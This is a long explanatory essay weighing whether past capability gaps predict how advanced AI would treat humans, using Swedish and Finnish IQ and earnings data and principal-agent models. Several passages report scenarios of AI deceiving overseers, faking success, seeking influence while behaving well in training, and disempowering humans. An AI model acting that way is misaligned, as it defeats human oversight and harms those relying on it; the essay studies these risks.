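# Do intelligence gaps between people, groups and nations predict how advanced AI would deal with humans?

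## The argument from past gaps, and what it assumes

Debates about the danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) draw heavily on comparisons with the past because no society has yet lived alongside machines that outdo people at every kind of mental work. The comparisons are with earlier encounters between a more capable and a less capable party: humans and other animals, European conquerors and the empires of the Americas, experts and the people who employ them, corporations and individuals. A capability gap is a difference in what two parties can do, whatever its source. Power is the ability to bring about what one wants when others want something else. People disagree about how far a capability gap leads to power, and both sides appeal to history.

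The alarming inference starts from cases of domination. The blog post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the common version, then raises a doubt about it. In this version, humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and they control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees, so an AI far smarter than humans would control our future. Other versions use human cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argues from the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, likens powerful AI to a country of geniuses.

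One reassuring argument about advanced AI is that the cleverest humans hold little power, so intelligence may be the wrong thing to fear. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on technology and history, made this case in a May 2026 essay, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, where he writes that "the physicists are not running the world."

### How an argument by analogy works, and how it fails

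Both inferences carry a pattern over from one pair of parties to another. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, even when the elements themselves have little in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the argument that people build on such a similarity. It has a source (the familiar case) and a target (the case in question), and it runs in three steps:

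1. The source resembles the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. So the target plausibly has that feature too, or one like it.

In the chimpanzee version of the argument, the source is the relationship between humans and chimpanzees, and the target is the relationship between AI and humans. In both, one party is much smarter than the other. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, and the conclusion is that AI would decide what happens to humans.

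The third step can be false even if the first two are true. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These resemblances were real, but Reid had not shown that any of them had much to do with life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for inferences of this kind. It does describe two conditions that Paul Bartha proposed in 2010: there must be a clear connection in the known case between the shared features and the outcome, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it.

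An argument fails the first condition if something other than the intelligence gap produced the outcome. Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, raises this objection to the chimpanzee comparison. He grants that humans, whose brains are roughly three times larger, do better at a wide range of cognitive tasks, though chimpanzees have better working memory. But he traces humans' present position to symbolic language and to technology that each generation improves on, and the great leap in both came long after the two lineages split. The first humans presumably had about the same potential to learn physics as people have today, but no one had yet developed any physics for them to learn.

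The objection weakens the comparison but does not refute it. Chimpanzees never accumulated a culture of that kind, and the obvious explanation is that their minds differ from human minds. An AI system that has learned from human writing also starts with much of what early humans lacked.

Famous examples are also a biased sample. Chroniclers write more about the small expedition that toppled an empire than about the one that turned back, so anyone who counts famous cases will overrate the odds of conquest. The reassuring examples have the same weakness. Patel cites Richard Trevithick, the inventor of the high-pressure steam engine, who died poor and lies in an unmarked pauper's grave, but one could as easily list inventors who grew rich. To estimate how often a gap ends in domination, one has to count the cases where it did not as well as those where it did.

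Relations between humans and advanced AI may also fall outside the range of anything observed. One reader of Patel's essay suggested that he was extrapolating from small differences among humans to a difference that might be more like the one between humans and lions. The objection is fair, but the comparison with lions has its own problem. Vinding argues that the step from no abstract understanding to some can happen only once, and that humans have already taken it, since they can reason about minds unlike theirs and no lion or chimpanzee can. Past cases therefore include modest gaps in intelligence between parties who both have language, law and science, and enormous gaps where one party has none of these, but not the disputed case of an enormous gap between two parties who both have them.

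### Two senses of intelligence

Patel's essay begins with a conversation in which somebody asked him what intelligence is, and he answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world by that definition, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes that he had basically defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

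His first answer resembles a well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measure intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) quotes this definition in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. It describes intelligence in the broad sense. Patel's questioner took it to mean that intelligence is getting one's way, and this reading makes the argument from past gaps empty. The more intelligent party then gets its way by definition, and an observer can identify that party only by waiting to see who wins.

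The words "wide range" partly avoid the circularity, because they mean that broad intelligence is not quite the same thing as power. Stalin got his way in one setting, at the head of one party and one state. In a foreign country without rank, he would have kept his cunning but lost nearly everything else, so his success in Moscow does not show that he would have succeeded across many kinds of situation. But nobody can rerun a ruler's life in other settings. In practice, people judge broad intelligence by results in the one setting that occurred, which makes the argument circular again.

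In the narrow sense, intelligence is skill at reasoning and solving problems, roughly what cognitive tests measure. Under this definition, the claim that intelligence brings power could be false, so it needs evidence. Patel doubts the claim. He guesses that extreme power may correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height, but he gives no figures.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the standard argument that AI threatens human survival also shifts between two senses of "intelligence". Its premises are that superintelligent AI would escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They hold that the first premise needs "general" intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, including reflecting on ethics, while the second needs only "instrumental" intelligence,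 the ability to pursue whatever goal one has. Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can reflect on whether to change that goal, but it will judge the change by how many paperclips would result, so it will nearly always refuse.

Häggström's repair makes the argument consistent. If superintelligence means an enormous ability to achieve goals, then humans would lose control of a superintelligence with different goals almost by definition. But the argument then depends on the claim that such a system is a realistic prospect. A definition can't answer Patel's question of whether training that improves a machine's reasoning also improves its ability to prevail over people who resist it.

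Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who see AI as a "normal technology", would rather drop the word "intelligence". They write that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale across species, and that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo belongs to, quotes this passage in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and replies with a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. Size is not well defined either, since it could mean height, weight or volume, yet a jumbo jet is larger than a human. The group argues that Mozart was likewise smarter than a tree shrew, and that nobody could make good predictions about the two without knowing that.

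The joke works because the jet wins on nearly any measure. AI systems may not outperform humans so uniformly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect them to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to make surprising errors even where they excel. Knowing that such a system is "smarter" therefore settles little unless one also knows in which domains.

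### What power rests on

Patel thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy have taught people to misread power, because their designers set out to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He argues that real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. His example is Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate. Companies are now making AI systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel sees no strong link between that and power. He rejects the picture of one AI outthinking the world, but he does not claim that AI is harmless. He allows that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has and, referring to the economist Garett Jones's work on national IQ, expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist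 ways.

A blog essay, *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, proposes a mechanism for this view. It describes much human power as "keyholder" power. People have filled the world with locks, and a powerful person is the key to many of them. A billionaire can move money because banks respond to his passwords and signature. The essay describes intelligence as the ability to get past locks without having been given the key, which computer security specialists call privilege escalation. It expresses doubt that any individual has ever achieved a truly drastic escalation of this kind, but argues that a superintelligence with a large enough lead could. It also argues that the chimpanzee comparison is imperfect because keyholder power did not exist until humans created it, so early humans had no locks to get past.

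The best reader reply to Patel's essay challenged his logic by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader argued that if the powerful are not the most intelligent people alive, this shows that other traits also matter, such as charisma, appetite for power and tolerance of risk, but not that intelligence is a weak input. This is right, because if high office takes reasoning, charm, ambition and luck, the winner will usually be strong in several of these and the best in none, however much reasoning contributes. Another reader replied that ten more IQ points would have made Trump worse at winning power, because instinct suits televised politics better than reflection does. Neither reader offered the data needed to assess these claims.

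Other replies accept Patel's account of human power but deny that it extends to machines. Under a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader argued that humans must pool their abilities because each of them has only some. A physicist may understand little about politics, and a politician may not know what physics could do for him. An AI could have both kinds of understanding and run as thousands of cooperating copies. If the copies share a goal, the AI would have much less need to win human trust to get work done. But humans would still control bank accounts, armies and public offices at the start, and an AI would have to persuade, deceive or outbid the people in charge of them. Those people might also hand over control willingly. Another of Patel's readers suggested a similar possibility, pointing out that the institutions that make AI smarter are also putting it to work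 in the economy, defence and government.

### Intelligence, knowledge, technology and organisation

Historical cases seldom isolate intelligence. The stronger party usually had some mixture of better reasoning, more knowledge, better tools and better coordination, and the word "smarter" covers all of these. The essay *Why intelligence isn't a thing* distinguishes reasoning from knowledge: a child may have few skills but learn quickly, while an adult with a certain kind of amnesia may show great expertise but learn nothing new.

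Trevithick's engine shows that the rest need not belong to the same people. The inventiveness was his, but other people could use the technology without being able to invent it. In Patel's telling, Trevithick died a pauper, while Britain profited from having a great many people like him, which helped it build an empire.

The mixture matters because some of its parts spread more easily than others. A weaker party can buy a gun or steal a design, and can learn a science within a generation or so. Copying a working army or civil service takes longer and often fails. Nobody has yet found a way to acquire a rival's raw reasoning ability, except by hiring the rival. A lead that rests on tools may therefore close quickly, and it is weak evidence about the effects of a lead in reasoning alone.

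### Five questions for any past case

A past encounter is useful evidence about AI to the extent that it can answer five questions.

1. How large was the gap? The answer depends on the yardstick, as Vinding's figures for chess illustrate. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating, a beginner stands at about 300, the best human rating ever is 2882, and estimates put the best possible machine at around 3600. In points, the best human is far closer to perfection than to the beginner. In results, a deficit of 700 points leaves the weaker player winning about 1.5 percent of the time. A gap that looks small on the scale can still mean near-certain defeat.

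2. In what did it consist? A lead in weapons, in knowledge of the enemy or in discipline is not a lead in intelligence, though any of them may have grown out of one.

3. How did the stronger party convert it into power? Conversion takes steps, such as making weapons, finding allies, growing rich or winning office, and each can fail. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates Narayanan and Kapoor's position, describes a long causal chain between gains in AI capability and effects on society.

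4. What resisted it? Laws, numbers, distance, disease and the weaker side's ability to learn have all blunted a lead at one time or another. Where nothing resisted, the case shows only what a gap can do unopposed.

5. Does the mechanism carry over to AI? An AI system can copy itself, which no conquistador could, and it begins without land, legal standing or a body. There is also a step that most discussions skip. As Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, observes, showing that AI systems would gain vast power does not yet show that humans would lose theirs. In a conquest the two usually went together, because the victor took the land and the offices that the loser had held. An argument about AI has to say what it would take from humans, and why it would need to.

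## Individuals: do more intelligent people end up with more money and power?

Patel and his readers argued about presidents and physicists without any test scores. *Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks*, an internet forum post, asked for figures. Most arguments that AI threatens human survival assume that control over the world rises rapidly with intelligence, but the poster had seen nobody try to measure the relationship, and suggested looking at how intelligent effective politicians are.

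For decades, Sweden's army tested nearly every young man in the country, and researchers have since matched the scores to records of who won office, ran a company or earned a high wage. The scores measure intelligence in the narrow sense.

### Politicians and their brothers

In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) assembled records of everyone who stood for the Swedish parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010, more than 200,000 people in all. About 50,000 of them won a seat. For the men born from 1951 to 1980, the researchers also had scores from the army's written test of problem solving and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical reasoning, which they treat as a measure of IQ. Most men took the test at 18, before university could affect the result, and they had a reason to try because a better score led to a better military placement.

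Scores run from 1 to 9. The average man scored 5.1, council candidates who lost 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. On the usual IQ scale, the average mayor was about 10 points above the population average (0.68 standard deviations) and the average member of parliament about 13 points above it (0.84 standard deviations).

This gap can look small or large, depending on the comparison. If the scores of members of parliament and of men in general follow bell curves of the same width, one man in five outscores the average member. Parliament has only 349 seats, so nearly all of those men do something else. But on the same assumption, men with an IQ above 130 are about five times as common in parliament as in the population, and men below 70 only a tenth as common. A man above 130 would then be roughly fifty times as likely to hold a seat as a man below 70, though the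 chance would be tiny for both. This gives some support to Patel's reader, who asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

Rich families might give their sons both higher scores and better political connections, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their brothers. Councillors' lead over their brothers was 70 percent as large as their lead over the population, so family background can explain less than a third of the gap. The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning ability, however, because councillors also beat their brothers on the army's leadership score. A psychologist assigns this score after interviewing recruits who did well enough on the written test and rating their social maturity, persistence, initiative and emotional stability.

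Scores also don't track power closely among top politicians. Members of parliament score higher than mayors, but Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, since municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP. The results may also depend on Sweden's political system, where parties rank their own candidates, voters seldom change the order, and parties appear to promote the more able ones. Results could differ in a country where candidates have to charm the public directly, and Dal Bó and colleagues warn against extrapolating from Sweden to the rest of the world.

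### Chief executives, doctors and economists

Dal Bó and colleagues also compared politicians with people in other elite occupations in 2011. The test scores again cover only men born from 1951 to 1980.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
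| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |

Doctors have the highest cognitive scores but earn a third of what the heads of large companies earn. Academic economists also outscore those executives, but they have the lowest leadership scores in the table. This fits Patel's remark about physicists, since the occupations with the best reasoners are not the ones that command people. Still, every occupation in the table scores well above the average man's 5.1. The leadership score also isn't fully independent of the cognitive one, because the army interviewed only men who had scored 5 or more on the written test.

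These figures show where people ended up, which depends partly on what they wanted. If the most able people mostly prefer medicine or research to politics, the data will understate how much political power their ability could have won them. This understatement matters for AI because the systems that worry people are the ones that would seek power.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies, using measures of their cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height taken at age 18. The median head of a large company was in the top 5 percent of the population on the three traits combined, and non-cognitive ability most distinguished chief executives from members of other skilled professions. Pay rose with the traits in nearly a straight line, but the traits' correlations with pay and company size were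 fairly low. An earlier version with the same title (Adams and colleagues, 2014) put large-company executives in the top 5 percent for traits and the top 0.2 percent for pay, which means 25 times as many men had traits at that level as had pay at that level. The traits accounted for less than a quarter of the pay gap between chief executives and the rest of the population.

The published study concludes that such traits seem necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient. Luck, ambition, contacts and being in the right industry presumably explain much of the rest. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm finds no sign that talent in Swedish finance improved, on average or at the top, even though finance wages rose sharply.

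When ability does raise earnings, it does so largely through education. *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* (Falch and Sandgren, 2008) followed people from a test at age ten through their earnings from age 20 to 65. Most of the return to early ability came through education, and only a small part came from a better chance of supervising others. Clever children get more schooling, and employers pay more to people with more schooling. Turning ability into money this way depends on other people's cooperation, and it mostly leads to a good salary.

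### The case that ability matters little

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the AI forecasting group AI Impacts draws a stronger conclusion from facts like these. She disputes the assumption that any lead in intelligence will eventually outweigh any disadvantage in money, allies, social standing or trust. She points out that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are smarter than average, but she describes the difference as slight. She adds that Mensa, the society for people with very high IQ scores, is not a major force in the world, and that geniuses today live much like everyone else.

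Her income figure is the most useful of these. Over a forty-year career it adds up to between $240,000 and $740,000, which is enough to buy a house in many places but too little to give someone much political power. The Swedish data support "slightly shifted" for councillors, who are about half a standard deviation above the average man, but support it less well for members of parliament. The point about Mensa is weak because Mensa is a social club that has never tried to govern anything. A club for tall people would not be a major force either, even though height may help a career.

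Grace also warns against treating the fame of clever people as evidence of power. Many people who become very successful through their intelligence are writers, actors, songwriters and comedians, who use it to impress an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, become rich and famous less often. Grace argues that if intelligence were so useful for strategy, people who used it that way should be rewarded at least as well as people who used it to impress. She concedes that the difference may be an accident of which fields give nearly all the rewards to a few people. That is probably most of the explanation, since a comedian can sell one performance to millions of people while an engineer's good decision usually improves one bridge. Her warning still holds, though, because a novelist's fame shows that readers enjoy a clever mind, not that the novelist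 could overcome opposition.

### Why a weak correlation can hide a strong effect

The usual reply to Grace is that a weak correlation between ability and earnings doesn't show that ability matters little. Among Swedish men, Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between the cognitive score and an earnings score, which compares each person's income with that of people of the same age, education and sector. The figure is on the low side because this comparison removes much of what ability earns through schooling. But a correlation also depends on how much people differ in the trait. When everyone in a sample has nearly the same ability, other things decide who does better, and the correlation is small even if ability has a large effect, which statisticians call range restriction.

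An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the correlation between ability and success is 0.30, with both measured in standard deviations. Then:

success = 0.30 × ability + everything else

The 0.30 is the slope, the average gain in success for each extra standard deviation of ability. Ability accounts for 0.30 squared, or 0.09, of the variance in success, and everything else accounts for the remaining 0.91. Now imagine a population in which ability varies five times as much, while the slope and everything else stay the same. Ability now contributes a standard deviation of 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 to success, which is a variance of 2.25. The new correlation is

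1.5 / √(2.25 + 0.91) ≈ 0.84

Widening the range of ability raises the share of the variation it explains from 9 percent to 71 percent, though an extra point of ability is worth the same as before. If the correlation starts at the Swedish figure of 0.17, the same widening raises it to about 0.65. Narrowing the range lowers the correlation. If chief executives vary half as much in ability as other people, a correlation of 0.30 in the population shrinks to about 0.16 among them, and the low correlations that Adams and colleagues found within that group are partly a result of how selected it is.

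The slope is therefore a better guide than the correlation to what a large gap would do. In the invented example, the abler of two people is more successful 59 percent of the time if they are one standard deviation apart in ability, and 99 percent of the time if they are ten apart. But a mind ten standard deviations above average in ability would, on average, be only three above average in success. About one person in 740, or more than ten million people worldwide, is already at least that successful. If the slope stayed constant, such a mind would almost certainly do better than an ordinary person, but it would not rule the world.

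All of this assumes that the slope stays constant far outside the normal range, which it may not. For example, taller men may do somewhat better in business, but a man ten standard deviations above average height would be about two and a half metres tall. Bodies of that size work badly, so the trend among men of ordinary height would be a poor guide to his career.

### Does the slope change at the top?

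One well-known study suggests that, above a certain wage, people who earn more are no more intelligent on average. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the army ability scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their wages. Ability and wages were strongly related overall. Above about €60,000 a year, however, average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Ability also levelled off at high levels of occupational prestige, though less markedly. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability. The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggested luck and social background as explanations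 and noted that the study covered only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

The Swedish result did not hold in Finland or Norway. The economist Marko Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish army data in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023). He found nearly the same curve as in Sweden for the lower 90 percent of earners, but at the top, where the Swedish curve goes flat, the Finnish one gets steeper. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average test percentile of about 60, men at the 90th about 68, and men in the top percentile 80. He later studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg. Their abstract, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports the same steepening in both countries. Some high-scoring men earned very little, but almost none of the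 top earners had the lowest scores.

Terviö calls the difference from Sweden a mystery. Top earners may take some of their income as capital gains, which wage data exclude, or future high earners in Sweden may have tried less hard on the test. The blog post *IQ & Income*, by Persistent Ruminator, suggests that the Swedish men were at an earlier stage of their careers. That is hard to reconcile with Terviö's account, since he chose earnings at ages 35 to 45 to match the Swedish study. Sample size doesn't explain the difference well either. The top 1 percent of the Swedish sample is only about 590 men, but the curve is flat across the whole top tenth.

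The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds. In the Finnish and Norwegian data, the top 1 percent of earners score about one standard deviation above median earners, close to the Swedish plateau. In Finland, only 29 percent of men in the top percentile of earnings were in the highest test band, which was designed to start at an IQ of about 126. Over the years the army had placed more men in the top bands, so 29 percent overstates the share with IQs above 126. This is evidence against the claim, made by one reader of Grace's essay, that most very high earners probably have IQs above 130. The data can't test that claim for billionaires, because Finland's statistical office replaces all wages in the top percentile with a single value.

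Another reason the Swedish plateau does not refute a constant slope is that Keuschnigg and colleagues measure how able men are at each wage level, while the worked example needs to know how well men do at each level of ability. If every extra point of ability added the same amount to expected income, but luck occasionally multiplied someone's income by ten, the top 1 percent would consist mostly of lucky people with fairly ordinary ability. Average ability would then level off among top earners, even though each extra point still added the same amount to expected income.

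Terviö sorted Finnish men by test score, as the example requires, and found that their average earnings percentile rose in almost a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, then slightly faster. The rise at the top was even clearer when earnings were measured in euros. He also cites a Finnish study in which about 7 percent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test had become inventors, against less than 1 percent of those below the median. So the best available evidence shows no sign of diminishing returns within the range the tests cover, and some sign of increasing returns. But that range is narrow, and an army test that puts everyone above an IQ of about 126 in one band can't show what happens at 160.

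### How wide is the human range?

People who expect AI to dominate often say that all these data cover only a small part of the intelligence scale. They argue that humans have nearly identical brains, so the gap between a dull person and a brilliant one is tiny compared with the gap between either and a superintelligent machine. If they are right, the weak link between IQ and power among humans is what range restriction would produce, and Grace's evidence is weak.

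Grace anticipates this reply and denies that humans are so alike. If they were, the gap between the best and worst human performers should be small compared with the range of ability below them. In chess, she puts the best players about 2,000 points above the worst on the Elo rating scale. Relying on guesses from an internet forum, she puts amateur play anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points above random moves. If that gap is 400 points, the human range is five times as wide and she is plainly right, but if it is 2,800, the human range is narrower and the comparison no longer supports her.

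Her other evidence from chess is firmer. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s, roughly when research on them began, and world champion level in 1997. If all human players were nearly equal in skill, computers should have passed from the weakest to the strongest quickly, but they took about forty years.

Chess ratings also reflect a great deal of practice, though. A grandmaster has studied for thousands of hours, and an equally gifted person who learned the rules last week would be near the bottom. The wide range in chess shows that similar brains can end up with very different skills, but not that people differ widely in the underlying ability that IQ tests try to measure, which is the ability measured in the Swedish and Finnish data. Grace's argument works better as a point about capability in general. If training alone can open a gap of 2,000 points between two people, then large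 gaps in skill already exist within human society, and the more skilled people mostly lead ordinary lives. But skill at chess is worth little outside chess, so this is better evidence about narrow skills than about a machine that was better at nearly everything.

The comparison also doesn't show how far AI could surpass the best humans, which is what matters for superintelligence. Grace discusses this separately and says that it varies by task. Nobody can beat a competent human at noughts and crosses, and weather is so chaotic that AI probably can't forecast it much further ahead than people do. She guesses that there is plenty of room to improve on humans in the areas that matter, but regards the question as open.

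### Reading the line beyond the data

The record is fairly clear for intelligence gaps of the size found among people. Higher ability improves the odds of gaining wealth and office, and very low ability nearly rules out both, but an advantage of one or two standard deviations is not enough to put someone in charge. Millions of clever people have little power, which counts against the claim that any lead in intelligence soon turns into control.

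The first difficulty in applying the line to a mind far outside the sample is that the IQ scale doesn't extend that far. IQ scores come from ranking people against one another. The highest-ranked of eight billion people would score about 195, and a score of 250 has no agreed meaning because there is nobody to rank there. The worked example used ten standard deviations for convenience, but no test could place an AI system at that point. So nobody can use the line to predict an AI system's prospects, even if the line is perfectly straight.

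Above the human range, the slope could also change for reasons that would never show up in human data. Among humans, a higher score mostly helps people do familiar jobs better, and the rewards depend on what employers and voters will give. A far more capable mind might find ways of getting what it wants that no human has thought of, which would make the slope much steeper. Alternatively, its plans might depend on people's cooperation as much as anyone else's do, and the slope would flatten.

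AI systems would also have a different starting point. Every man in the Swedish data could own property, sign a contract, vote and stand for office, whatever his score, and anything he gained from his ability was in addition to those rights. Grace imagines AI systems that have none of these rights and that people treat with suspicion. Human data can't show how much ability it would take to make up for that, because almost everyone in the data started with these rights.

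## Experts and servants: when the more capable party works for the less capable one

AI systems start out working for people, and people have long employed others who are more capable than themselves. Patients hire doctors, ministers rely on civil servants, and shareholders leave companies to managers who know the business far better than they do. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson considered the extreme case of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, looking for people to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that a more capable agent would leave the child worse off, and suspected the child would be better off.

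Hanson was answering Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that people could lose control of the future without a sudden coup by a machine. In the first part of his account, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. People direct powerful systems using measurable proxies for what they want, and over time the proxies match what they want less and less. Investors who want to affect the world, for example, end up surrounded by advisers who trick them into thinking they have. In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence for themselves. These systems score well in training because that helps them gain influence, and they behave well until people could no longer recover if many of them failed at once.

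Hanson read Christiano's argument as a claim about principals, who delegate tasks, and agents, who carry them out. Because a principal can't fully observe an agent's work, the agent may gain more than the least it would have accepted, and this excess is called an agency rent. Hanson thought it plausible that rents grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so that an agent who produces twice as much also takes about twice as much in rent. On his reading, Christiano's argument required rents and losses to grow so much faster than this that people end up worse off than they were without AI. Hanson knew of nothing in the economics of agency that supported such growth.

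### Where agency rents come from

Suppose a queen hires a steward for a project that will visibly succeed or fail. If the steward works hard, which costs him 10 in effort, the chance of success is 0.8. If he idles, it is 0.4. The queen can't see whether he works, so she pays only for success, and she can't fine him for failure because his pay can't fall below zero. Call the payment for success *w*. The steward works only if this leaves him at least as well off as idling:

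0.8*w* − 10 ≥ 0.4*w*

So *w* must be at least 25. If the steward's alternative to the job is worth nothing, a *w* of 25 gives him a rent of 0.8 × 25 − 10 = 10, which is the amount he gains beyond what he needed to accept the job. If the queen could watch him work, she would pay him 10 for the effort itself, and he would earn no rent.

More generally, if effort costs *c*, and success has probability *p* with effort and *q* without it, then

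*w* = *c* / (*p* − *q*)  and  rent = *q* × *w*

The rent equals what the agent could expect to collect by idling.

| Steward | Success with effort | Apparent success without effort | Payment for success | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0.4 | 25 | 10 |
| Better at the task | 0.9 | 0.4 | 20 | 8 |
| Better at the task, and able to fake success | 0.9 | 0.7 | 50 | 35 |

A steward who is better at the task earns a smaller rent, which supports Hanson. But if he can also make an idle project look like a success 70 percent of the time, the queen has to pay far more to make honest work worth his while. Greater intelligence would presumably make him better at both the task and deceiving his employer, which have opposite effects on the rent. A steward who always succeeded when he worked would still earn a rent of 6.7, whereas the rent grows without limit as the chance of faking success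 approaches the chance of real success.

The queen would stop paying long before that. Suppose success is worth 60 to her. After paying the steward, she keeps 28 on average with the ordinary steward and 36 with the one who is better at the task. With the one who can fake, she does best to pay nothing and keep the 24 she can expect from projects that succeed anyway. A principal who understands her situation can always choose to pay nothing, which is one reason losses in such models stay modest.

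If she doesn't know that he can fake success, she will keep offering 20. The steward will then idle and collect 14 on average, more than the 8 he would net by working. The queen will see a success rate of 70 percent and be left with 10, less than if she had offered nothing.

### What economists have studied

For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the economic literature for models closer to the AI case and asked several contract theorists for help. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists have more often studied the reverse, such as a firm that exploits the mistakes of the individuals it contracts with. Hanson is right that the standard models assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents, but they usually assume a perfectly rational principal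 too. The two parties then differ only in what they know, so the models can't show what a gap in reasoning would do.

Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in the assumptions can change the conclusion, so they expect no general answer to how large AI rents would be. Complex and opaque tasks raise rents because they are hard to monitor. Competition lowers rents because an employer can pick the agent with the smallest incentive problem. AI systems are easy to copy, which should increase competition, but copies of a single system that can fake success would give an employer no real choice.

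Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson an example of what this leaves out. A principal rewards an agent for cutting carbon emissions and has only carbon capture in mind, but the agent could also use a chemical reaction that would indirectly kill everyone. Garrett said that such a model is easy to write, and that economists may have paid it little attention because its conclusion follows so immediately. He warned against reading the literature as proof that such outcomes can't happen.

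When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether he expected enormous rents, he said no. He expected ordinary rents to make AI systems rich gradually, giving humans, until now the only great power on Earth, a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Rents measure what an agent gains from a job, not what it later does with those gains. In Carlier and Davidson's example, an agent spends her wages on a gun and shoots the principal, and none of that harm counts as agency rent.

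Christiano also answered the example of the young monarch, arguing that the child is worse off once the king next door acquires much smarter advisers. Competition between the kingdoms becomes too complex for the child to follow, so the child has to leave more and more decisions to advisers to keep up. This is a good reply because it removes the safe option in the worked model, where the queen can decline to employ a steward she doesn't trust. If she has rivals, she may lose her kingdom by declining.

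Hanson puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the relationship between humans and AI differs radically from the agency relationships economists have studied, and notes that Google Scholar lists 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent". He has also dismissed complaints about the models' assumptions as generic, since people can make them about any theory. That is a fair general warning, but here the models leave out the feature in dispute, an agent who reasons better than its principal. If only two papers include such an agent, the size of the rest of the literature is not much evidence either way.

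Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). He argued that economists mostly study agents in places where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals, and that nobody can count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI. The models assume that courts will enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson think this assumption is plausible if AI systems are about as smart as humans, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They add that people would promptly stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to a contract. That conclusion is hasty, because in Christiano's account people either fail to notice the problem or depend on the systems too heavily to stop.

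Enforcement would not solve everything either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that contracts between people usually don't, and perhaps can't, specify what to do in every contingency. A human employee can fill the gaps with common sense and knowledge of local custom. An AI system has to learn such unwritten terms in training.

### Regents and slave soldiers

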